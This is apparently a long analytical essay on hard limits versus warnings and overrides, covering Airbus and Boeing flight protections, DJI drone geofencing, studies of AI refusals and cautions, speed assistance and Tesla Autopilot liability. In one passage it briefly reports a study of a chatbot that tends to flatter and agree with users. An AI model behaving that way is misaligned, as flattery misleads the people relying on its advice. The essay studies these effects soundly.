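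The autonomy argument doesn't apply easily to pilots, because they also risk their passengers' lives. Their claim to the final say rests on their knowledge, since they can see the situation that the designer had to imagine years earlier. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation.

Captain Ron Rogers, who chaired the association's committee on the subject, asked what happens when a pilot sees a mountain ahead. The structure has a 50 per cent safety margin, so it should withstand about 3.8 g. A harder pull brings the aircraft out of a dive sooner. Rogers granted that more than 3.8 g might damage the aircraft, but added that its integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

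A simplified calculation, which isn't the association's, gives an idea of the stakes. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, and pulling n times its weight, loses a height of roughly

h = v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1))

before it levels off, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 180 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, it loses about 130 metres at 2.5 g and about 70 metres at 3.8 g. The extra 60 metres could decide whether the aircraft clears a ridge. At lower speeds the wing stalls before it can produce 2.5 g, so the load limit costs the pilot nothing.

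Pilots have needed more than 2.5 g before. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) recounts how a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about six miles. The crew passed 5 g as they pulled out of the dive, and large parts of the tail broke off, but they landed the plane in San Francisco. John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have got into the dive, because its computers would have given up altitude to regain speed as it slowed.

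Lauber also replied that hard limits let pilots react at once. A pilot facing terrain can pull the stick all the way back. The computers then bring the wing to its best angle, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. The pilot doesn't have to worry about stalling or breaking the aircraft, whereas pilots of conventional aircraft have to raise the nose gradually, at about three degrees a second, to avoid doing either.

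Rogers's committee tested the two designs by flying simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Boeing's soft limits had no distinct advantage, and pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. The evaluation team still preferred Boeing's design. The Air Line Pilots Association called that preference subjective and said it was based on the possibility of situations that designers hadn't foreseen. The tests couldn't measure whether soft limits would help in such situations, because the team had planned every manoeuvre and the systems were working.

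These results complicate the third premise. An Airbus pilot gives up some control at the aircraft's limits but gains confidence when flying within them, so a block can help an expert do what they are trying to do. But the expert has to know about the block and trust it. When the committee reported, no American airline was following Airbus's full-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent.

The committee recommended combining the designs, with a hard limit for ordinary use and an override for emergencies. Rogers suggested a button that would allow an extra half g at each press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that half a g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use the button. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 already had a similar override for its engines. Its pilots could get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar, which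 they were unlikely to do by accident.

Boeing's design let 777 pilots exceed the 2.5 g limit but gave them little information about when they were doing so. The only sign was the growing force on the controls.

### When sensors fail

A hard limit can be dangerous if the computer is wrong about what the aircraft is doing. The association reports that lightning has welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place, causing false stall warnings. A pilot who couldn't override a protection that relied on those vanes might be unable to fly slowly enough to land.

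In September 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and began to aquaplane. The software blocked reverse thrust until it sensed weight on both main wheels, to keep pilots from using it in the air by mistake. With too little weight on the wheels, the computers treated the aircraft as still flying and blocked the systems that would slow it down. By the time these became available, not enough runway was left. Airbus later changed the logic, but in 1999 pilots still had no manual override, although the accident report had recommended looking into one.

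Airbus says its protections survive any single failure but that some or all of them can disappear after several. Pilots may therefore lose the limits they are used to when they are already dealing with other failures.

An override doesn't help if the crew can't tell that they need it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots had switches that could cut off the motor the software was using, but they first had to recognise what was happening while several warnings were going off.

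Accident statistics don't show which design is safer. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89 per cent lower for the latest generation of airliners, which have flight envelope protection. That generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, so the figure combines aircraft with hard limits and aircraft with soft ones. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. Comparing the two designs directly would be difficult because so few of these aircraft lose control.

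### DJI replaces its blocks with warnings

Drones are nearly the opposite case. Many operators are amateurs, the person flying is safe on the ground, and a collision could kill people in an aircraft. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its software compared the drone's position with a map and prevented flights in restricted zones, such as those around airports and prisons. In other zones, operators could fly only after DJI unlocked the drone.

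On 13 January 2025, DJI began turning its restricted zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the operator but doesn't prevent the flight. It had started making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier (DJI, 2025). In November 2025, DJI extended the change to the rest of the world and announced that the unlocking service would close in early 2026.

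DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold operators responsible for where they fly, and none had required geofencing in the decade since DJI introduced it. Most drones must now broadcast an identifying signal called Remote ID, which works like a number plate. DJI also said the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk", though it cited no figures.

The argument from responsibility is weak if it is meant to show that operators have a right to choose. Flying a drone near an airport without authorisation is illegal in the United States and endangers other people, so Mill's principle doesn't protect it. Holding the operator responsible after a collision also doesn't help the people on the aircraft that the drone hit.

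DJI had a better argument about people who were allowed to fly, because it was blocking flights that the responsible authority had already approved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, can approve many flights instantly through an automated system, but operators then had to apply to DJI as well. According to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), even emergency responders with official clearance could wait hours or days for an unlock code.

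DJI's map was also inaccurate. In 2018 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Study finds drones flying into danger* reported that DJI's zones restricted some areas for no safety benefit and left others without enough protection. In response, DJI redrew the zones, for example with bow-tie shapes that followed the approaches to runways. In 2025 it adopted the FAA's data.

In principle, DJI could have solved both problems without removing the block, by using the FAA's map and unlocking the drone automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight. Unauthorised operators would still have been blocked, and rescue teams would have avoided the wait.

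Remote ID could replace a block if it deterred enough people. In the invented example above, each flight costs other people an expected $500. If the authorities caught one offender in a hundred, the fine would have to be about $50,000 for operators to bear the full expected cost. Remote ID lowers the fine needed by making offenders easier to catch. But operators can switch it off on drones under 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), and DJI's geofencing had covered those drones too. Deterrence also doesn't work on people who don't know they are breaking a rule.

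Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, according to Engadget. Some of that evidence comes from *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019), a study in Tampa, Florida, that used a receiver to record 258 flights by DJI drones over 19 days.

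| Zone | Effect at the time | Flights detected |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Block | 0 |
| Authorization | Operator had to unlock the drone | 2 |
| Enhanced Warning | Warning | 129 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts flight to some extent. The 129 flights were half of the total, but the share of operators who ignored the warning is unknown because the receiver couldn't detect people who read it and stayed on the ground. The heeding rate would be 50 per cent if another 129 people did so, and zero if nobody did. The zones also covered different places, some of which may have attracted few flights anyway. The absence of flights in the restricted zones is stronger evidence, because it shows that the block was at least not failing often.

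Blocks did fail at Daytona Beach. In an earlier study there, Wallace's team detected drones inside a zone where operators needed DJI's permission to fly, and couldn't establish how the drones had got in.

### Incidents since the change

On 8 or 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. This was several days before DJI ended geofencing in the United States, though some reports connect the two events. Geofencing may not have applied anyway. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, reports that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed outside the temporary flight restrictions around the fires. But Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* says that a restriction was in force in the area, and that a drone needs an internet connection before take-off to receive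 new restrictions. The operator later pleaded guilty and admitted losing sight of the drone, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*.

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored university study, predicted that the change would probably bring more drones into protected airspace. The researchers had already recorded a suspicious flight over a federal prison and a county jail in Indiana. Their data end before the change.

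Reported drone sightings have not risen as the forecast might suggest. The FAA recorded 1,674 in 2024 and 1,859 in 2025, up 11 per cent, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it recorded 919, about 10 per cent fewer than the 1,023 in the first half of 2025. The 1,023 is the 2025 total minus the figures for the later quarters in Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026). The near-doubling in Magill's title compares winter with spring, and sightings tend to rise in warm weather.

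*Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026) reports that drone sightings at Germany's 15 international airports rose from 101 in the first half of 2025 to 166 in the first half of 2026. DJI had removed its blocks in Germany in January 2024, so both figures come from after the change. The rise could be a delayed effect of the removal, or people may have been watching for drones more closely.

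Sightings are also unreliable. In June 2026 the pilot of a JetBlue airliner reported hitting a drone near New York, but inspectors found no damage. The FAA found no evidence of a drone behind a report from Newark three days earlier. Reports don't usually identify the drone's maker, and American owners received DJI's change only when they updated their app. It would be useful to compare how often DJI drones entered the same zones before and after the update, using receivers like the one in Tampa, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

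Collisions are easier to confirm but rare. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable ones between 2017 and April 2026, about two a year, so only a very large shift in the rate would be detectable. The data so far don't rule out either DJI's claim that the change did no harm or its critics' prediction.

### Experts, lay users and bystanders

The second premise is strongest for experts. A trained pilot with a few seconds to spare can understand a warning and may know something the designer didn't. The third premise also holds for pilots, because a hard limit restricts a machine they can't step away from. The first premise adds little support, since most professionals take risks on behalf of passengers or patients. Experts therefore have a good claim to an override, but that claim depends on their competence and weakens wherever tests show that they do better with the limit.

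Lay users have a stronger claim under the first premise when they risk only themselves. Someone who uses a poor model to translate a menu, for example, is entitled to decide how much a bad dinner matters. The second premise is doubtful for lay users, but that doubt is a better argument for checking their understanding with a stop they can override than for blocking them. The third premise often fails as well, because a maker who withholds a convenience leaves users free to manage without it.

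The first premise is false for bystanders. An airline passenger hasn't accepted the risk a drone operator takes, and warning the operator doesn't change that. A block is therefore permissible, but it isn't always better, because bystanders can also benefit when a system is used outside its limits, as when a drone finds a missing child.

### People with no better alternative

An operating envelope describes where a system meets its maker's standard, but a system outside its envelope may still be better than the user's other options. Suppose a nurse in a remote clinic has software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its maker tested it on adults, and the patient is a child. Suppose too that the software detects 90 per cent of pneumonias in adults and 70 per cent in children, while the nurse alone detects 50 per cent. If the software raises no more false alarms than the nurse, blocking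 it makes the child worse off. If a radiologist who detects 90 per cent can look at the image within an hour, blocking the software does some good.

The nurse knows whether a radiologist is available, but the software normally has no information about this. This is the best argument for leaving the decision to the user. It doesn't depend on a right to take risks, because the child bears the risk. But nobody has measured the 70 per cent figure. The true figure might be 30, and a confident wrong answer could persuade the nurse to send the child home. A useful warning would state that the maker has never tested the software on children and that a specialist should read the image if one can be reached. Calling the software "unsafe" for children, without saying more, would not help the nurse compare it with the alternative.

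Makers can't exempt everyone who claims to have no alternative, since users would learn to make the claim, as some doctors learned to enter false values. Requiring users to give a reason that someone later reviews would discourage false claims without stopping the nurse. When other people bear the risk and gain nothing, and there is time to ask, a third party should decide. For example, a rescue team that wants to fly a drone near an airport can ask air traffic control, which knows where the aircraft are and can move them.

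The ground-proximity systems that Rogers's committee described gave crews 5 to 60 seconds' warning before impact, which is too little time for a pilot facing a mountain to ask anyone what to do. An override can help only if the designer has already put it within reach and the airline has trained the pilot to use it.

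## User trust and acceptance

A driver who uses a steering assistant every day forms a view of what it can do. Blocks and warnings affect that view, and so does their absence. The earlier calculations compared blocks and warnings one alarm at a time, so they left out any effect on the driver's other trips.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is what the user believes the system can do, reliance is what the user leaves to it, and acceptance is whether the user tolerates its limits. These don't always go together. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw a banner above the conversation disclosing this. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A user can also trust a system without accepting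 its limits. For example, a driver may switch off a speed limiter because they fully trust it to hold the car at the limit.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust means expecting too much, and under-trust means expecting too little. In a hypothetical example, a steering assistant completes 95 per cent of motorway trips without help but only 50 per cent of trips through villages. Two-thirds of a driver's trips are on motorways and the rest are through villages. If the driver expects the assistant to complete 80 per cent of trips on any road, the driver is right on average but over-trusts it in villages by 30 percentage points and under-trusts it on motorways by 15.

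### What users infer from a block

Supporters of blocks argue that a system that works everywhere looks to users as if it is fit for use everywhere. If the assistant starts in the village, the driver may assume that the carmaker tested it on such streets, whatever the manual says. If it won't start there, the driver learns about the limit without reading anything. In the example, the driver would then use the assistant only on motorways, and experience would soon raise the driver's estimate from 80 per cent to the correct 95.

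The opposing argument is that users take the absence of a block as a guarantee. Suppose the assistant can't detect fog and manages only 50 per cent of motorway trips in it. A driver who expects it to manage 80 per cent over-trusts it by 30 points. A driver who has come to expect 95 per cent, because the assistant refuses to start in villages, over-trusts it by 45 points. The same block can therefore make trust more accurate at the limits a system detects and less accurate at the limits it misses.

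Misinformation researchers call the second problem the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool for highlighting fallacies in web pages, describes it as the tendency to see unlabelled content as more accurate than it is. *SpanUQ* (2026), which marks the uncertain parts of a language model's answer, similarly warns that readers may infer that someone has checked the unmarked parts. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because measures based on consistency then rate the claim as certain.

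With the runway monitors described earlier, the model was still wrong on about 17 per cent of the images that set off no alarm, compared with about 20 per cent of all images. A pilot should therefore trust a result without an alarm only slightly more than the model's results in general.

### When an AI withholds its answer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) asked 198 people whether images from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had been too uncertain to classify any of these images, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right half the time. With each image, participants saw the model's guess, a note that the model had deferred, both or neither.

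Participants were right 61.9 per cent of the time when they saw only the note, and 58.4 per cent when they saw neither the note nor the system's guess. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people concentrate harder. Adding the guess to the note cancelled most of the benefit, with accuracy at about 59 per cent, judging by the averages they report. A wrong guess shown alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. *Know What Not To Know* (2023), in which 108 participants labelled sentences, also found that people did worse with wrong suggestions than when the system abstained.

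Having an AI answer available also makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even in a study of 310 people where every AI answer was wrong. Offering money for accuracy did not remove the effect.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that withholding an answer can still mislead people. In their study, 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI model estimated the likelihood of each cause. One group saw all the predictions. For the other, the software withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the software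 would have withheld the prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its usual level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did when shown wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The causes still shown may also have come to mind more easily. In the wildlife study, the screen showed nothing else to rely on, which could explain why withholding worked better there.

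When the model deferred, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. This could mean that people learn how to interpret a deferral, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare such groups.

### Do refusals change trust in the other answers?

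*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals make people trust a system's other answers more. In the study, 599 people saw an AI system's responses to 18 questions, of which it refused none, two or four. Participants rated the answers they received as equally accurate however many questions the system refused, so there was no sign that refusals led them to treat the other answers as guaranteed to be correct.

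Participants were right not to trust the system's answers more when it refused some questions, because the researchers had made half of the answers false whether or not it refused any. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice if refusals did make the remaining answers more reliable.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people followed advice rather than how they rated it. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. An AI advised one group on every decision, but abstained on some randomly chosen decisions for the other group. People who considered themselves experts followed the advice more often when the AI sometimes abstained, while people who didn't consider themselves experts tended to follow it less.

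The self-rated experts relied on the advice more, even though it was equally good in both groups. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the experts no longer having to keep weighing the AI's judgement against their own. This did no harm because all the advice was sound, but the same effect could have led people to follow bad advice.

Neither experiment fairly tests whether users learn an AI's limits from being blocked. In both, the AI stayed silent on questions that were chosen at random or spread evenly, so participants had no boundary to discover. A driving assistant that never starts in villages gives its driver a much clearer pattern.

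NHTSA reports that drivers speed less while speed assistance systems are on but seem to learn little from them. In one trial, 78 Maryland drivers with past speeding citations received alerts for four weeks, and their speeding began to return within two weeks after the alerts ended. But these drivers probably knew they were speeding. A driver who learns that an assistant can't follow a worn centre line has more reason to remember it.

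### Answers given with a caution

A system can also express uncertainty when it answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For some, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

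| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without cautions | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal cautions | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person cautions | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person cautions made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal cautions had effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from questions the AI got wrong, which suggests that the cautions reduced over-reliance without causing much under-reliance. People without the AI still did at least as well, partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a useful product would be.

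The researchers placed the cautions at random, so an answer without one was no more likely to be right. This allows a rough check on whether people treat a missing caution as a guarantee. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, 43.6 per cent of people who had seen first-person cautions on other answers answered correctly, compared with 32.8 per cent of those who had seen impersonal cautions and 33.0 per cent of those who never saw a caution. First-person cautions therefore seem to have made people warier of answers without one, and impersonal cautions do not seem to have made them less wary, though Kim and colleagues did not test these comparisons for significance.

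General disclaimers may do less than a caution attached to a particular answer, which at least tells the reader which answer to check. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated how much disclaimers influenced them, and the average was no higher for information from AI than for financial or medical information. A banner at the top of AI content scored 3.11, about the same as no disclaimer (3.12). Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence.

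The first-person cautions lowered people's desire to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was.

### Accepting a refusal

In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. They rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when the system refused two of 18 questions, but made no clear difference when it refused four.

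On average, people rated the systems that refused about as highly as the one that always answered. But people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so removing refusals to please them would expose them to more errors.

*Learning from AVA* (2026) found a similar split in interviews about AVA, an AI system for policy and development research that replies "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. One user called this reply "half of the answer". Another threatened to switch to Google, which might well return a less reliable answer.

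### What drivers will tolerate

Speed assistance offers a more direct comparison of warnings and limits. In *ISA in the USA?*, a survey for IIHS, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) randomly assigned 1,802 American drivers to read about one of three systems. The first gave a warning, the second pushed the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, and the third stopped the car from accelerating further.

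| Share who agreed | Warning | Resisting pedal | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system would be acceptable | 63.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| I would keep it turned on | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Acceptable at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33.2% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| Acceptable at 10 mph over the limit | 79.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| A good idea to require it in all new cars | 65.7% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

The differences in general acceptability were no longer significant after adjustment for differences between the groups, such as how useful people thought the system was. Drivers were still 28 per cent more likely to say they would keep the warning on than to say they would keep the limiter on. Some of that preference may come from the wording, since only the description of the warning included a promise that the system would record nothing about the driver.

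More people wanted a law requiring the speed limiter than would keep their own turned on. These views can be consistent, because a driver benefits when other people slow down but bears the inconvenience of their own limiter. The same drivers might object to a carmaker that added limiters when its competitors did not.

Drivers could turn off any of the systems in the survey for the trip, and could override the pedal and the limiter by pressing harder, so the survey did not ask about a limit that drivers could not override. NHTSA cites a Swedish study in which only about half of drivers would accept a speed limiter outside their control, while a majority would accept one they controlled.

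Drivers who tried speed assistance systems reacted differently from those who read about them. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020) describes a University of Leeds experiment in which 30 people drove a 14.3-kilometre route in a simulator with five designs. One beeped at intervals while the car was speeding, another vibrated the pedal, and a third made the pedal harder to press. The last two limited the car's speed unless the driver deliberately pushed past the limit, and one of them also vibrated the pedal.

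Drivers rated the speed limiter without vibration the most pleasant design and the only satisfactory one. The beeps and the vibrating pedal on its own annoyed them most. They found the beeps worse when they imagined a passenger, who would hear that they were speeding but wouldn't notice the limiter. None of the designs clearly improved compliance with speed limits, but these drivers had mostly kept to the limits without help.

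Users can therefore prefer a quiet limit to a persistent warning. The American survey described a gentler warning that stopped after 30 seconds, which may explain why the warning did so well there. The simulator study also had only 30 drivers, and none of them used the limiter in everyday situations, such as when they were late for work.

ETSC points out that a system's benefit depends both on how much it reduces speeding and on whether drivers leave it on. Combining the American answers with Carsten's British estimates gives a rough comparison. A limiter that 44.8 per cent of drivers keep on would prevent about 5.4 per cent of injury accidents, and a warning that 60.6 per cent keep on would prevent 1.6 per cent. In Carsten and Tate's older estimates, both designs prevent 10 per cent of injury accidents when used with ordinary speed limits. On those figures, the warning would prevent more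 accidents than the limiter, 6.1 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the people who switch a system off are typical drivers. In the survey, drivers who often speed were as likely as those who rarely do to say they would keep it on. But NHTSA cites research in which serious offenders were more likely than others to disable or override speed assistance, so the true benefits are probably smaller than calculated.

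### The seat-belt interlock

The American seat-belt interlock is the best-known example of an enforced limit that lost public support. NHTSA's rules led carmakers to fit it to most 1974 models. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers wore belts more often in these cars than in 1973 models, which had only a light and a buzzer.

Many drivers hated the interlock. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and some owners fastened the belts permanently behind them or disconnected the system. In October 1974, Congress responded to the backlash by prohibiting NHTSA from requiring interlocks. It also barred the agency from requiring a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, which ruled out a persistent warning as well.

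The seat belt interlock was harder to accept than a limit on driver assistance because it disabled the whole car rather than one function. It also interrupted every trip, including the shortest and safest, mainly to protect the people it annoyed. A maker who wants to avoid a similar reaction can withhold only the function that can't handle the situation, and test the block on ordinary nuisances, such as groceries on a seat, before selling it.

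### Workarounds

People who can't get an enforced limit repealed may find a way around it. Some Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate the force of their hands. In 2018 NHTSA told the maker of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it to American drivers. The weight prevents both the reminders and the lockout that follows them, so a driver who uses one and falls asleep may be in more danger than if the car had only given warnings.

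The number of people who bypass a block matters less than how much of the harm they would cause. If 10 per cent of drivers bypass a block, and those drivers would have caused 40 per cent of the crashes it was meant to prevent, the block prevents 60 per cent of those crashes, not 90. Serious offenders seem more likely to disable speed assistance, so designers should expect the drivers who bypass a block to account for a disproportionate share of the harm.

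One way to reduce cheating is to measure the driver's attention more directly. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering column, although drivers in AAA's tests managed to delay the camera systems' alerts too. Each improvement also makes the monitoring more intrusive, and drivers who never cheated may stop supporting it.

Some users work around a block because it stops them from doing something legitimate. Makers can also remove that motive by drawing the boundary more accurately or providing an official override.

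A block may work better than a warning even if some people defeat it. Drivers can ignore a warning chime without effort, but to defeat a lockout they have to buy a device or learn a trick. A driver who has misunderstood the driving assistant's limits is unlikely to do either, so the block still stops them. The maker needs some other deterrent for drivers who are determined to get around it.

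## Liability when a warning is ignored

When a driver ignores every warning and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the system's maker should pay as well as the driver. If a clear warning always protected makers from lawsuits, they would have little financial reason to block dangerous uses. If a warning never protected them, they might block uses that do more good than harm.

### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

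In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and it recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's design, for example because of a bad weld. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. It can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate, which lawyers call failure to warn. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless.

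The steering assistant in the village works as its engineers intended, so it has no manufacturing defect. An injured pedestrian would argue that the assistant should not have started there, or that the carmaker had not properly warned the driver.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in Benavides v. Tesla, describes two tests that courts use for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe.

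A clear warning helps the maker more under the consumer-expectations test, because a consumer who knows that the assistant can't follow a worn centre line expects less of it. Advertising can raise those expectations again.

The risk-utility test resembles the earlier comparison of blocks and warnings but adds engineering costs. In an invented example, drivers ignore the village warning on 100,000 trips a year, and crashes on those trips do $300,000 of harm. Drivers value the assistant at $1 a trip, and engineering the block would cost $50,000 a year. If driving by hand caused no crashes, the block would prevent $300,000 of harm at a total cost of $150,000. But if the same drivers would have done $200,000 of harm by hand, the block would prevent only $100,000 of harm, which is less than it costs. Juries seldom have such figures, so they often must judge from expert testimony what would have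 happened without the system.

To win a failure-to-warn claim, an injured person must show that the warning was inadequate and that the inadequacy caused the injury. Makers have no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. Florida courts generally reject claims about the wording of a warning the user never read, unless the maker's mistake kept the user from reading it. A claim that the product's design was defective therefore matters more when people ignore warnings altogether.

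### Can a warning replace a safer design?

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American law in books called Restatements, which courts often adopt but don't have to. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), section 402A, comment j, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective.

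The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) takes the opposite view in section 2, comment l. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The reasons given are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to comply. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough. The evidence from hospitals and browsers supports comment l on the facts, since it shows that people ignore some of the warnings they see.

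The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998). A mechanic had fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel and leaned over it while inflating it. A label warned against doing this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. The tyre exploded, and the court upheld the maker's liability because a safer design was available.

A federal appeals court applying Maryland law reached a different result a year later, in Hood v. Ryobi America. The user had taken the guards off a power saw despite several warnings, and the blade flew off and injured him. The court held that the warnings were sufficient and that Maryland law did not require the maker to predict that people would disobey them.

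Even where courts follow comment l, a maker doesn't have to add every possible block, because the injured person still has to show that the missing block would have been a reasonable design. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court declined to make the Third Restatement's approach to design defects the only one, and people suing there can rely on either test.

### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame, and an injured person's own share reduces what they can recover. If a driver suffers $10 million of harm and the jury finds them 67 per cent responsible and the carmaker 33 per cent, the carmaker owes the driver $3.3 million in some states. In most states it owes nothing, because the driver bears more than half of the blame.

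A bystander who did nothing wrong can recover at least the maker's share of the damages. Whether the victim was a bystander or the driver matters a lot for driver assistance, because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

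Comparative fault therefore gives makers more reason to protect bystanders than to protect users from their own choices, which roughly fits Mill's principle. It also weakens DJI's argument for removing its blocks because the operator is responsible, since the operator and the maker can both be responsible for the same collision.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a rural two-lane road with no central divider that pedestrians often used. The road was outside the limits in Tesla's manual, which also warned against using Autosteer where pedestrians might be present, but the car let McGee turn it on there.

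The car limited its cruising speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. McGee later agreed that a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds away at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and gave only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

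In the three months McGee had owned the car, his inattention had triggered 23 lockouts, or "strikeouts", many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla had recorded his misuse but had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of the system.

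### The June 2025 ruling

McGee settled with the plaintiffs, Fortune (2025) reported, and they continued their case against Tesla. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in its favour without a trial. On 26 June 2025 she dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. A judge ruling on such a request must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, so she decided only that a reasonable jury could find for them.

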